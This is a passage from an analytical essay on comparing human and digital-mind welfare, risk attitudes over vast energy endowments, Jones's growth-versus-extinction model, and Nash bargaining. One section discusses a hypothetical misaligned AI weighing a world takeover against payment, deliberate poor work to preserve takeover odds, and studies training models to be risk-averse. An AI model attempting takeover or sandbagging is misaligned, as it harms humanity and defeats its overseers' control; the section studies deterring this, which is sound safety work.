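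Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. The methods also ignore the emotions by which we usually judge how much someone wants something. And powerful parties may not accept the methods, which give them no more weight than parties with no power or alternatives. Weighting each party by its bargaining power would solve this last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes close to "might makes right".

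Whether these objections matter depends on what we use the scale for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish a claim about how strong people's preferences really are from a rule for treating people fairly, or for reaching an agreement when there is no fact to find. Equalising the range of a being with extremely strong preferences can be a reasonable way to limit its influence, even though it misstates their strength. A planner who wants to know how much good a watt does needs to know how strong the preferences really are, and giving every being an equal say doesn't show that.

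Any such rule also rewards dishonesty. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on the same research, reports that the group found no clearly best method, and that any method that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless one party dictates the result. A developer of digital minds wouldn't need to lie, because it could build minds whose real preferences have whatever shape the rule favours.

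### Scales based on experience

A hedonist, who thinks welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, can try to compare experiences by multiplying their intensity by how long they seem to last. The case for this is strongest when the minds are alike. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A faithful digital copy of a person, running at human speed, should therefore have w = 1. If such a copy had a zero point of 1 watt, the planner would let biological humans starve.

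We have no instrument that measures the intensity of experience in unfamiliar minds, and people struggle to measure it even within their own lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. They also quote Dostoevsky, who said one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy, though they doubt that he would have made the trade. A comparison that also includes felt duration must address Mogensen's doubts about whether a second that feels longer counts for more.

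Counting neurons or computations avoids having to measure feelings. If welfare is proportional to computation, w is the amount of computation a human brain does divided by the amount a digital mind does. With zero points of 100 watts for a human and 1 watt for a digital mind, humans are worth supporting only if each digital mind does less than 1% as much computation as a human brain. If welfare grows with the square root of computation, the threshold is 0.01%.

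*Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on Reducing Suffering, gives arguments both for counting the parts of a brain and for counting whole animals. If we gradually separated one brain into two, it would seem odd for the amount of welfare to double at some point while the parts kept doing the same work, which supports counting the parts. But an animal responds to its situation with a single action, however many neurons contributed, which supports counting whole animals. The essay leans towards a value that grows with brain size, but less than proportionally. Shiller adds the practical difficulty that a total number of computations means little until we know how many a given amount of welfare requires.

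Another possible unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a being can detect. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this in the nineteenth century. If a human can distinguish 100 steps between the worst and best feelings, and another being can distinguish 200, the second has twice the range by this measure. This ties welfare to something experimenters can test. However, a being could make finer distinctions without feeling more strongly. A programmer could replace a pleasure signal that has 256 levels with one that has 65,536, and each mind would count for 256 times as much without any pleasure becoming more intense.

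Researchers have already tried to compare the welfare of very different minds in order to help farmed animals. A being's welfare range is the difference between its best and worst possible experiences. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives the ranges of 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, relative to a human's. The estimates assume that the animals are sentient, that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and that the best pleasures are as intense as the worst pains. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, the researchers reviewed about 90 traits and estimated the range at roughly 52% of a human's for pigs and 33% for chickens.

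If a digital mind had a chicken's welfare range, and the same proportional increase in power moved both it and a human through the same fraction of their ranges, w would be about 3. For w to reach 100, the digital range would have to be under 1% of the human one. However, the method used to estimate a chicken's range may not carry over to digital minds. Traits such as guarding a wound suggest pain in a chicken partly because chickens and humans share ancestors and have similar nerves, whereas a program could copy the behaviour without the mechanisms that produce it in animals.

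### The two-envelopes problem

A planner might try to average the candidate scales because there are so many. Suppose the planner thinks w is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000.

- Measured in digital units, a human unit is worth 1 or 1,000, and the average is 500.5. This is above the threshold of 100, so each human gets about 1,360 watts.
- Measured in human units, a digital unit is worth 1 or 0.001, and the average is 0.5005. A human unit is then worth about two digital units, which is below the threshold, so the planner supports no humans.

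Both calculations use the same beliefs but different units. In digital units, the large numbers appear in the case where humans matter more, while in human units they appear in the case where digital minds matter as much as humans.

Reducing Suffering illustrates the problem with a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. Either an elephant counts as much as a human, or it counts a quarter as much because it has fewer neurons. (The quarter is based on an outdated neuron count, but this doesn't affect the puzzle.) Relative to the human, the two elephants are worth 2 or 1/2, which averages 5/4, so we should help the elephants. Relative to the two elephants, the human is worth 1/2 or 2, which also averages 5/4, so we should help the human. The problem is named after a puzzle about two envelopes of money, in which similar reasoning tells you to keep swapping.

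The essay argues that the puzzle can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we know that what matters is the rate of firing in certain pleasure centres of the brain. We have measured it in humans but not in elephants, and we think two elephants together are equally likely to have half or twice as much as one human. The human figure is fixed at 1 and the elephants' expected figure is 1.25, so creating two happy elephants is better than creating one happy human. This holds even if we use the elephants as the reference point, as long as we keep track of the actual amounts.

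This suggests holding the human unit fixed, because we know from our own experience what human welfare is like. Doing so also avoids infinite averages. If digital minds might have no welfare, a human unit might be worth infinitely many digital units, so its average value in digital units would be infinite. In human units, the same possibility only lowers the value of a digital unit. A planner who is 99% sure that digital minds feel nothing, and who takes w to be 1 if they do feel, should value a digital unit at 0.01 human units. A human unit is then worth 100 digital units, which is the threshold, so even this much doubt about digital welfare only just makes humans worth supporting.

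Fixing the human unit also has problems. A digital mind that reasoned the same way would fix its own unit, so in the example above it would value a human unit at 500.5 digital units, while the human planner valued it at 2. Each side would give the other more weight than the other gave itself. We also don't have a single human unit. Someone who thinks a certain pleasure matters either twice or half as much as a certain fulfilled desire can run the same pair of calculations on their own welfare.

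When the uncertainty is about values, Reducing Suffering argues that the puzzle can't be solved. We can't find out whether size matters in itself by measuring an elephant. Each answer gives a different utility function, and we can multiply either function by 1,000 without changing what it recommends, so we can make their average favour whichever we like. Scaling both functions to run from 0 to 1 gives a tie in the elephant case. But the same rule tends to favour selfishness for someone unsure whether only their own welfare matters, because it's much easier to move one person towards their maximum than to move all animals towards theirs.

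Using the geometric mean of the ratios would remove the asymmetry. For 1 and 1,000 it is about 32 whichever unit we use, so this planner wouldn't support humans. But expected utility theory gives no reason to average that way.

Reducing Suffering instead recommends imagining a parliament in which each view has a faction, and letting the factions bargain. In the planner's case, the faction that believes w is 1,000 wants about 2,700 watts for each human, or 2.2 × 10^13 watts for everyone. This is about three parts in 100 trillion of the smaller endowment, so the faction that believes w is 1 would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Bargaining therefore easily supports humans, even though averaging the weights can leave them with nothing.

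### What research on AI welfare can add

Much recent work is about whether AI systems have welfare, and only a little is about the amount. AI Cognition Initiative describes a project that builds on the animal estimates, using their probabilistic approach to estimate the chance that an AI system is conscious. This helps if we hold the human unit fixed, because we can then multiply the digital figure by that probability. But the probability doesn't measure how much a conscious system's pleasures would count.

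Shiller comes closer to a scale when he estimates how many digital minds there will be. He scores systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, including stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence, then squares the sum and divides by 225. He intends the result to measure how much a system seems to have a mind, not its welfare. Used as a welfare scale, it would rule out large differences in advance, because a system with the lowest score on every trait would still count a ninth as much as one with the highest.

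Caviola and Saad asked experts to forecast digital welfare. They say that we can define an individual's welfare capacity in several ways, depending on the conditions we imagine the individual in, and that it isn't obvious that we can legitimately add up capacities across individuals. The experts may therefore have understood the forecasting question in different ways.

Asking digital minds to rate their own welfare would not show how their units compare with ours. Today's language models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, and developers then train them further on how to answer, so a model that rates its wellbeing at 7 out of 10 may only be repeating what a person would say. Even an honest and accurate rating, like a human's, would show only where the model's current wellbeing falls on its own scale, not how large that scale is.

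Choices are somewhat more informative. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field, reports that Anthropic introduced a "bail button" for distressed behaviour. If a system reliably left only some interactions, researchers could learn which ones it preferred to avoid. A choice between continuing to run and stopping altogether might even show where the zero point of its welfare lies. But these choices wouldn't show how large a unit of its welfare is, and training could change them without changing how the system felt.

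Better evidence could come from a mind that has been both biological and digital. A person whose brain had been copied into software might compare a headache before the copying with one afterwards, as we compare today's headache with last year's. Her judgement would be reliable only if her memory and the copy were accurate. It would also apply only to minds like hers, while the planner's sum depends mostly on minds designed to be as efficient as possible.

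### What needs no common unit

If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome ranks higher under any positive weights. For example, if digital minds made the economy more than 10,000 times as large, both sides would prefer policy C to an economy that humans had to themselves, so C would rank higher whatever w is. Likewise, both lose from a war that destroys part of what they could have divided.

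Some protections against very bad lives may also be acceptable to both sides. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans can thrive without anyone creating superhumanly bad lives, and that a great many moral views consider such misery terrible. They would include preventing it in any consensus policy, even if that required some sacrifice from humans. *open strategic questions for digital minds* suggests a right for AI systems to end their own existence. This could limit how bad their lives get, and it might discourage humans from becoming dependent on them. The limit would work only if the system could recognise a bad life and were free to leave it, however its suffering compares with ours.

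When the total is fixed, unanimous preference can rank far fewer divisions. Humans would rather receive 1% of it than 0.01%, digital minds would rather humans receive 0.01%, and no fact about either side's own preferences makes one division better overall. Bargaining theory can still pick a division, because it relies on what each side could get without an agreement instead of on a common unit of welfare.

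## Gambling for everything or taking a small share for certain

A party with some chance of winning everything, by force or by luck, can compare that chance with a guaranteed share using only its own welfare function, so it doesn't need a unit of welfare in common with anyone else.

### The certainty equivalent

Suppose a party wins the whole endowment with probability p and otherwise stays at its zero point. If its welfare is logarithmic, winning gives it ln(R/x0) and losing gives it 0, so the gamble's expected welfare is p · ln(R/x0). A guaranteed amount x is exactly as good when

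ln(x/x0) = p · ln(R/x0)

This amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Solving for x and dividing by R expresses it as a share of the endowment:

s = (R/x0)^−(1−p)

At the smaller endowment, an even chance of getting everything is as good as a certain share of 10^-7.5, or about three parts in 100 million. That share would still give each of eight billion people about three billion watts. The table compares this result with those from other welfare functions.

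| Welfare function | p = 0.5, R = 10^15 | p = 0.5, R = 10^35 | p = 0.9, R = 10^15 | p = 0.9, R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| η = 0.9 | 0.13% | 0.10% | 36% | 35% |
| Logarithmic | 3 × 10^-8 | 3 × 10^-18 | 3% | 0.03% |
| η = 1.26 | 1.4 × 10^-14 | 1.4 × 10^-34 | 7 × 10^-12 | 7 × 10^-32 |

A linear party demands a share p of the endowment. For η below 1, the party demands a nearly fixed share of a large endowment, approaching p^(1/(1−η)) as the endowment grows. For η above 1, it demands a nearly fixed quantity, because its welfare has a ceiling and the gamble's expected welfare is at most a fraction p of that ceiling. With η = 1.26 and an even chance, that quantity is about 14 times the zero point, however large R is. Humans with this welfare function would trade an even chance of all the reachable stars for 1,400 watts each, which is less than the world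 average today.

With logarithmic welfare, the certainty equivalent in watts is R^p · x0^(1−p). It grows more slowly than the endowment, so it becomes a smaller share of it. If the endowment becomes 10^20 times larger, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of it becomes 10^10 times larger in watts but 10^10 times smaller as a share of the endowment.

The formula also makes the percentages for policy C break-even probabilities. A guaranteed 0.01% is as good as a 73% chance of the whole smaller endowment or an 89% chance of the whole larger one. Humans with logarithmic welfare who already had the 0.01% should refuse to gamble it for the whole endowment at lower odds, if losing would leave them at the zero point.

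The value of the gamble also depends on what happens to the losers. If humans who lost would keep the sunlight that strikes the Earth, about 10^-10 of the smaller endowment, an even chance of everything would be worth as much to them as a certain 0.001% of that endowment, about 300 times more than in the table. If losing meant death and they valued death at −10 units, the same chance would be worth about 150 times less than in the table. A party that holds the total view and can create new lives values resources linearly, so it demands a share of p even if each life has logarithmic welfare.

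### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones studied a gamble in which losing means human extinction. In his simplest model, a planner decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Death has a welfare of zero.

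Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the expected loss of life. With v(c) again standing for the value of a year of life in years of consumption, the planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. Here g/δ is 10. Jones puts v(c) at 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

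With the logarithm, the value of life, v(c), rises by one unit each time consumption grows by a factor of e, so going from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. That requires 40 years of 10% growth, over which the total risk of extinction is 33%. With η = 2, v(c) rises much faster and reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With η = 3, the risk is 2%. In slides on the same result, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs simply aren't very risk-averse.

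A planner with logarithmic welfare doesn't always take the gamble, though. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and the planner never turns the AI on. The result also depends on the zero point. If the starting value is 4.2, as Jones and Klenow's older figures imply, instead of 6, the planner would accept a total extinction risk of 44% when the yearly risk is 1%, and 15% when it is 2%.

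In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows over time, at 2% a year without AI. The planner either adopts AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction, or never adopts it. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. In the most extreme case, AI makes consumption infinite immediately. "Longer lives" means that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

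| Curvature η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With η of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because welfare has a ceiling and Americans are already close to it. With η of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values above 1.

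Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't run into the ceiling. The planner discounts future welfare at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future worth a third more at any standard of living, which by itself justifies a 25% risk. A planner who cares more about the distant future would accept even more risk for longer lives. When Jones lowered the discount rate so that halving the death rate took the total from 0.55% to 0.05%, the acceptable risk with longer lives rose to about 91%, even for η = 3. Without longer lives, it fell to about 1%.

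Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. He also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

The simple model also leaves out growth without AI and the option of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, adds both. When the economy can grow by 2% a year without AI, the planner has less reason to use AI. In the case that changed most, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner no longer used AI at all. The post also considers a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% less risky per year of use. The pause was worthwhile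 only if the curvature was low and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the reduction was 10%. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighed the gain in safety.

Jones's argument gives people much less reason to gamble once they are guaranteed a small share of a vast endowment, but with logarithmic welfare some reason remains. If death counts as zero, the largest acceptable risk of death is one minus the ratio of present welfare to welfare after winning. If welfare is logarithmic and now stands at six units, people should accept up to an 83% risk of death to gain the Sun's whole output, and up to 76% to gain just 0.01% of it. Once they have the 0.01%, they should accept at most a 27% risk to gain the rest. That limit is 11% for the larger endowment, and about one in 100 billion for the Sun's output with η = 2.

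### Paying AI systems not to gamble

An AI system could face the same choice. Suppose a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, thinks it has an even chance of taking over the world. If it values resources linearly, its developers would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation the better option.

A logarithmic system would accept a smaller guaranteed amount, but still a large one. If failure left it with 100 watts, it would need about 3 × 10^14 watts for certain, or 15 times the world's present energy use, to give up an even chance of the smaller endowment. A bigger endowment would raise that amount. For this reason, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends the bounded function 1 − e^(−αw).

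Suppose the system expects its developers to honour an offer of payment with probability q, and expects a takeover to succeed with probability p. It prefers to cooperate if the payment is larger than

x = (1/α) · ln(q/(q − p))

With α = 0.01, q = 0.51 and p = 0.5, this gives the $394 mentioned earlier. If the system is 90% sure of payment, $81 is enough. But if it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive, no offer is large enough.

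The $394 is the present value of all future payments, equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts the future at 10% a year. For a system that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, that is 1.2 cents per million tokens, or about 0.1% of what leading laboratories charge. Thornley and MacAskill would pay tens to thousands of times more than the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AI systems may deserve it. They would also pay every running copy, since copies may not care about money that goes to other copies.

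Some functions from the family used so far, such as η = 2, also have a ceiling. But a system with a constant η becomes more willing to risk a given sum as it gets richer, whereas one with a constant α accepts the same bets with $1 or $1 million in the bank. Trainers can therefore tell whether its choice is correct without knowing how rich it thinks it is. If a system with a constant α refuses a gamble once, it will also refuse a long series of independent gambles of the same kind, so a large number of copies would have no reason to agree to all gamble.

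The value of α can't be too high, or the system would prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a 51% chance of $394. It can be much lower than 0.01, because even a price of $3.94 million is only about $1,000 a day.

Payment could also stop a misaligned system from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose a useful task would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A system with linear utility would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while a system with α = 0.01 would do it for $1.99.

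### Objections

The formula implies that a system that is almost certain to win will accept a payment instead only if it is even more certain to receive it. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect weaker systems to come first and think these could be paid to reveal their true goals and to help make later systems safe.

An AI system may also struggle to trust an offer, because developers control nearly everything it sees and many people will make it fake offers. Thornley and MacAskill reply that developers can easily afford small payments, so they can build up a long record of making them. Because small payments could be enough, outsiders could also try to bribe the system. But even an offer of the whole universe wouldn't help them if the system thought they were less likely to pay than its developers.

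A clever system might also decide that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe is foolish. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference seems unwise but argue that it is consistent. It satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can exploit the system through a series of trades that it accepts but that leave it worse off overall. This removes one reason for the system to change its preferences, though it might still change them for other reasons.

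The function's behaviour below zero is harder to defend. Like the bounded value function 1 − e^(−T/B), it falls exponentially once things get worse than nothing. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, a system that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A system that cared only about human welfare in this way might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise combining this kind of risk aversion with following instructions within fixed limits, rather than with the goal of maximising welfare.

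They also conclude that fear of catastrophe usually wouldn't push a system towards takeover. Suppose there is an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent and a payment would let the system soften. If the system rebels with a 50% chance of success, it faces a 10% chance of an unsoftened catastrophe. If it cooperates with a 51% chance of payment, it faces a 9.8% chance. The system prefers to cooperate because softening a catastrophe is nearly as good to it as preventing one.

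There is also an argument for leaving AI systems willing to gamble. A system that would attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of success would probably fail, and a failed attempt might convince governments of the danger more effectively than a confession that developers had paid for. But there is a real chance that an attempt would succeed, and a failed one might look like an ordinary malfunction. Paying for a confession avoids the risk of a successful takeover, provided the training has worked.

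### Does caution learned at low stakes last?

Developers can train systems on gambles over a few hundred dollars, but not on gambles over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to much higher ones. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and trained it to choose between low-stakes gambles as a system with α = 0.01 would.

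They compared several methods. One trained the model on 1,000 worked answers. Another, called tie training, replaced 300 of those examples with questions in which two or three options were equally good. A third, direct preference optimisation, used 600 pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the cautious answer to the one with the highest expected payoff.

In one medium-stakes test question, the model played an artificial agent with $70,000 in the bank. It could choose a gamble with an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing the $70,000, or one with a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing the $70,000. The second gamble has a far higher expected value. But with α = 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad that the first is better because it has a smaller chance of loss.

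At astronomically high stakes, the untrained model chose the cautious option 2.45% of the time.

| Training method | Cautious choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Worked answers | about 65% |
| Tie training | about 67% |
| Direct preference optimisation | about 46% |

The stakes spanned 98 orders of magnitude, compared with 35 between the larger endowment and its zero point. The researchers found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. The caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and a user's money, and it did not significantly harm the model's general knowledge. Another technique, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, worked better on Llama than on Qwen or Gemma.

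These results show that the training affects choices far outside the range it covered, but even with the best method, the model chose the wrong option a third of the time. That would be a serious failure rate for a system with many copies and many opportunities. The choices were also hypothetical, and a small model answering a multiple-choice question has nothing to gain by hiding its real preferences.

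Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, found that part of the effect came from the question format. When they replaced the list of options with a free-form allocation of money, models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods often answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues tried describing the desired attitude instead. They wrote a short first-person account of a risk-averse character, gave it to a copy of the model, and trained the original to respond as that copy did to 960 open-ended situations, none of them multiple-choice. When the test's format was changed, the best of these models at each of two Qwen sizes chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers or pairs. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well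 or better, and the larger Gemma model refused gambles it should have accepted on every question near the borderline. All four models also came to favor immediate rewards more, an unintended change that might matter if developers want to defer a system's payment.

Without such training, most leading models seem to be moving toward risk neutrality instead. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.3, and GPT-5.6 as worth about 9.5, which the researchers count as fully risk-neutral. They suggest that newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate the expected value and choose the higher number. But Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often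 refused to choose, so greater capability doesn't always lead to risk neutrality.

The tests used only even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it can act. But if a system valued resources as GPT-5.6 values tokens, it would want about half the endowment to give up an even chance of getting all of it. At the scale of the Sun's output, that share is 16 million times what a party with logarithmic welfare would accept.

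## Bargaining between a party with logarithmic welfare and one with linear welfare

An even chance of the Sun's output is worth as much as a guaranteed half of it to a party with linear welfare, but only as much as a guaranteed three parts in 100 million to humans with logarithmic welfare. Any guaranteed human share between those two figures is therefore better for both sides than tossing a coin for everything. Bargaining theorists try to work out which of these splits the two sides should agree on.

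### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people who can help each other should expect to get from a deal. His solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, where each person's gain is their utility under the agreement minus their utility if they reach no deal.

In his example, Bill and Jack barter a few small objects. Bill's book is worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack, while Jack's pen is worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill. The best deal is for Bill to give Jack his book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill added his box, which is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 8 and 6 and the product only 48.

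The method needs no common unit of welfare. If we multiplied all of Jack's utilities by 1,000, every product would be 1,000 times larger, so the same swap would still have the largest product. A planner who maximized the sum of the two utilities would instead start giving everything to Jack.

Nash derived the product from four conditions:

- The two don't settle for a deal if another would be better for both.
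- Changing the scale of someone's utility function doesn't change the deal.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- Removing options that they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

These conditions lead to the deal with the largest product of gains. We can choose the scales so that this deal gives each person a gain of 1. Because the two can also choose at random between deals, no available deal has gains that add up to more than 2. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the situation would be symmetrical and they would choose 1 each. Removing the unavailable deals should not change that choice.

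The condition about scales has the odd consequence that digital minds 10,000 times as efficient as humans at turning power into welfare would get no more power from a Nash bargain than if they were only as efficient as humans. Volij and Winter (2002) give a similar example in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, where two people divide 50 poker chips. If the chips become worth two cents each to one player and stay at one cent for the other, the division doesn't change.

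### Solving it for humans and a linear party

Suppose humans have a welfare of ln(sR/x0) from a share s, the other party values its share 1 − s linearly, and both get zero if they don't agree. The product to maximise is

(1 − s) · ln(sR/x0)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

(1 − s)/s = ln(sR/x0)

With the smaller endowment, s is about 3.1%, and with the larger one it is about 1.3%. As a check on the first figure, ln(0.0312 × 10^15) and 0.9688/0.0312 are both about 31.1.

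Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. Each side should get the same fraction of the gain it would have in its own best outcome, meaning the best one that leaves the other side no worse off than at the fallback. When both fall back to zero, this means that

ln(sR/x0) / ln(R/x0) = 1 − s

Humans get 7.5% of the smaller endowment and 4.0% of the larger. This is more than they get under Nash's rule, because equal fractions require the linear party to give up several per cent of the endowment, however little extra welfare humans get from it.

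The table also covers a fallback in which the two sides fight over everything, each with an even chance of winning. The "kept" columns show how much of the whole endowment's value each side gets.

| Rule and fallback | Human share, R = 10^15 | Kept by humans / linear party | Human share, R = 10^35 | Kept by humans / linear party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, zero for both | 3.1% | 90% / 97% | 1.3% | 95% / 99% |
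| Kalai–Smorodinsky, zero for both | 7.5% | 92.5% / 92.5% | 4.0% | 96% / 96% |
| Nash, coin-flip conflict | 3.4% | 90% / 97% | 1.35% | 95% / 99% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, coin-flip conflict | 6.3% | 92% / 94% | 3.4% | 96% / 97% |

The coin flip changes little because it improves both fallbacks. Under all four rules, each side gets at least 90% of the welfare it would get from the whole endowment, which is what Shulman and Bostrom hoped policy C would achieve. But the human share is 130 to 750 times the 0.01% in that policy.

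Nash's solution gives 0.01% only if the linear party has much more bargaining power. A common way to represent unequal power is to raise each gain to a power before multiplying, which changes the condition to

(1 − s)/s = (b/a) · ln(sR/x0)

where a is the weight on humans and b the weight on the linear party. For s to be 0.01%, b must be about 400 times a at the smaller endowment and 140 times a at the larger.

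The weights can also stand for numbers of bargainers. If every human and every digital mind bargains separately, the ratio b/a is the number of digital minds per human. With eight billion humans and a single linear party, humans would get nearly everything. With the 4 × 10^25 digital minds that the smaller endowment could run, each valuing its own power linearly, each human would get about 118 watts, just enough to be better off than at the zero point, since no one accepts a Nash bargain that is worse than their fallback. The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as a party, which Nash's conditions don't specify.

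### Why the more cautious side gets less

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when a bargainer becomes more averse to risk, they get a worse deal and their opponent gets a better one. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem for both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions.

The reason is that, at an equal split, the linear party would accept a greater risk of a breakdown to get a little more. Suppose the two are about to split the smaller endowment equally, and each could demand another 0.1% of it. The linear party would go from 50% to 50.1%, so it should be willing to run a 0.2% risk of ending up with nothing. Humans would gain 0.002 units on top of 33.8, which justifies a risk of only 0.006%, so the linear party can push harder. At a human share of 3.1%, both sides would run the same risk for another 0.1%, about one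 in 1,000, and neither has an advantage.

The next table applies Nash's rule to humans with different values of the curvature η, who still face a linear party and have a fallback of zero.

| Curvature η | Human share, R = 10^15 | Fraction of full human welfare | Human share, R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.1% | 90% | 1.3% |
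| 1.1 | 0.56% | 98% | 0.008% |
| 1.26 | 0.03% | 99.9% | 0.000002% |
| 2 | 0.000003% | over 99.99% | 3 × 10^-18 |

Humanity's share falls as η rises, as the theorem requires. But humans keep a larger fraction of their full welfare, because the value they would get from extra resources falls faster than their share does. A very risk-averse humanity would get a tiny part of the endowment and have almost no reason to mind. If η is 1.1 and the endowment is all reachable stars, humanity's share under the Nash bargaining solution is close to its share in policy C, even with equal bargaining power.

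The theorem has limits. Rausser and Simon show that the outcome under Nash's rule depends on how a bargainer feels about risks of outcomes worse than the agreement, including a breakdown. Someone can be more cautious than another person about every gamble between good outcomes and still be the tougher negotiator. The part of humans' welfare function near the fallback therefore affects the deal, even though humans would end up far above the fallback. If a breakdown meant death and humans valued death at −10 units, their share of the smaller endowment would fall from 3.1% to 2.4%. If a breakdown left humans with the Earth's sunlight and the linear party with nothing, the human share would instead rise to 4.8%.

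The effect can also reverse. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a player worse off than having no agreement. A more risk-averse player then has to get better terms to compensate for the danger. Suppose any agreement carries a 10% chance of something terrible happening to humans, while the linear party keeps its share either way. Nash's rule gives humans 3.2% of the smaller endowment if they value the terrible outcome at −10 units, and 4.7% if they value it at −100.

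Volij and Winter ask why two risk-averse people's attitudes to risk should affect how they split a dollar, when the agreement they reach contains no risk. They suggest that this happens because expected utility theory uses a single curve for both how people value extra money and how they feel about gambles. They work instead with a theory by Menahem Yaari, in which people value money linearly but can still dislike risk because they put too little weight on the chance of good outcomes. If both players are risk-averse in this sense, they split the dollar equally, however risk-averse each one is.

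On Yaari's theory, humans who refuse gambles only because they dislike uncertainty would get half of the endowment instead of 3%. But surveys of life satisfaction suggest that extra money adds less to the lives of richer people. If so, the theory leaves out the main reason for humans to accept a small share.

### When there is nothing to trade

Nash's rule divides the gains from an agreement, and sometimes there are none. If each side securely owns half of the endowment and cares only about power, every watt one side gains is a watt the other loses. Humans could give away a tenth of their half and lose only 0.3% of their welfare, but they would get nothing in return. The division stays at 50–50 however different the two welfare functions are. The 3.1% above depends on both sides starting with nothing.

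Uncertainty about how much they will have can let both parties gain from a trade. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a blog post, tells a story about two friends who don't know whether they will both be poor, with 10 gold each, or both be rich, with 40. Amicus has diminishing returns, while Vespasian wants each extra coin more than the last. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they are poor, and Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they are rich. If Amicus's welfare is the logarithm of his gold and Vespasian's is the square of his, a transfer of five coins makes both better off on average.

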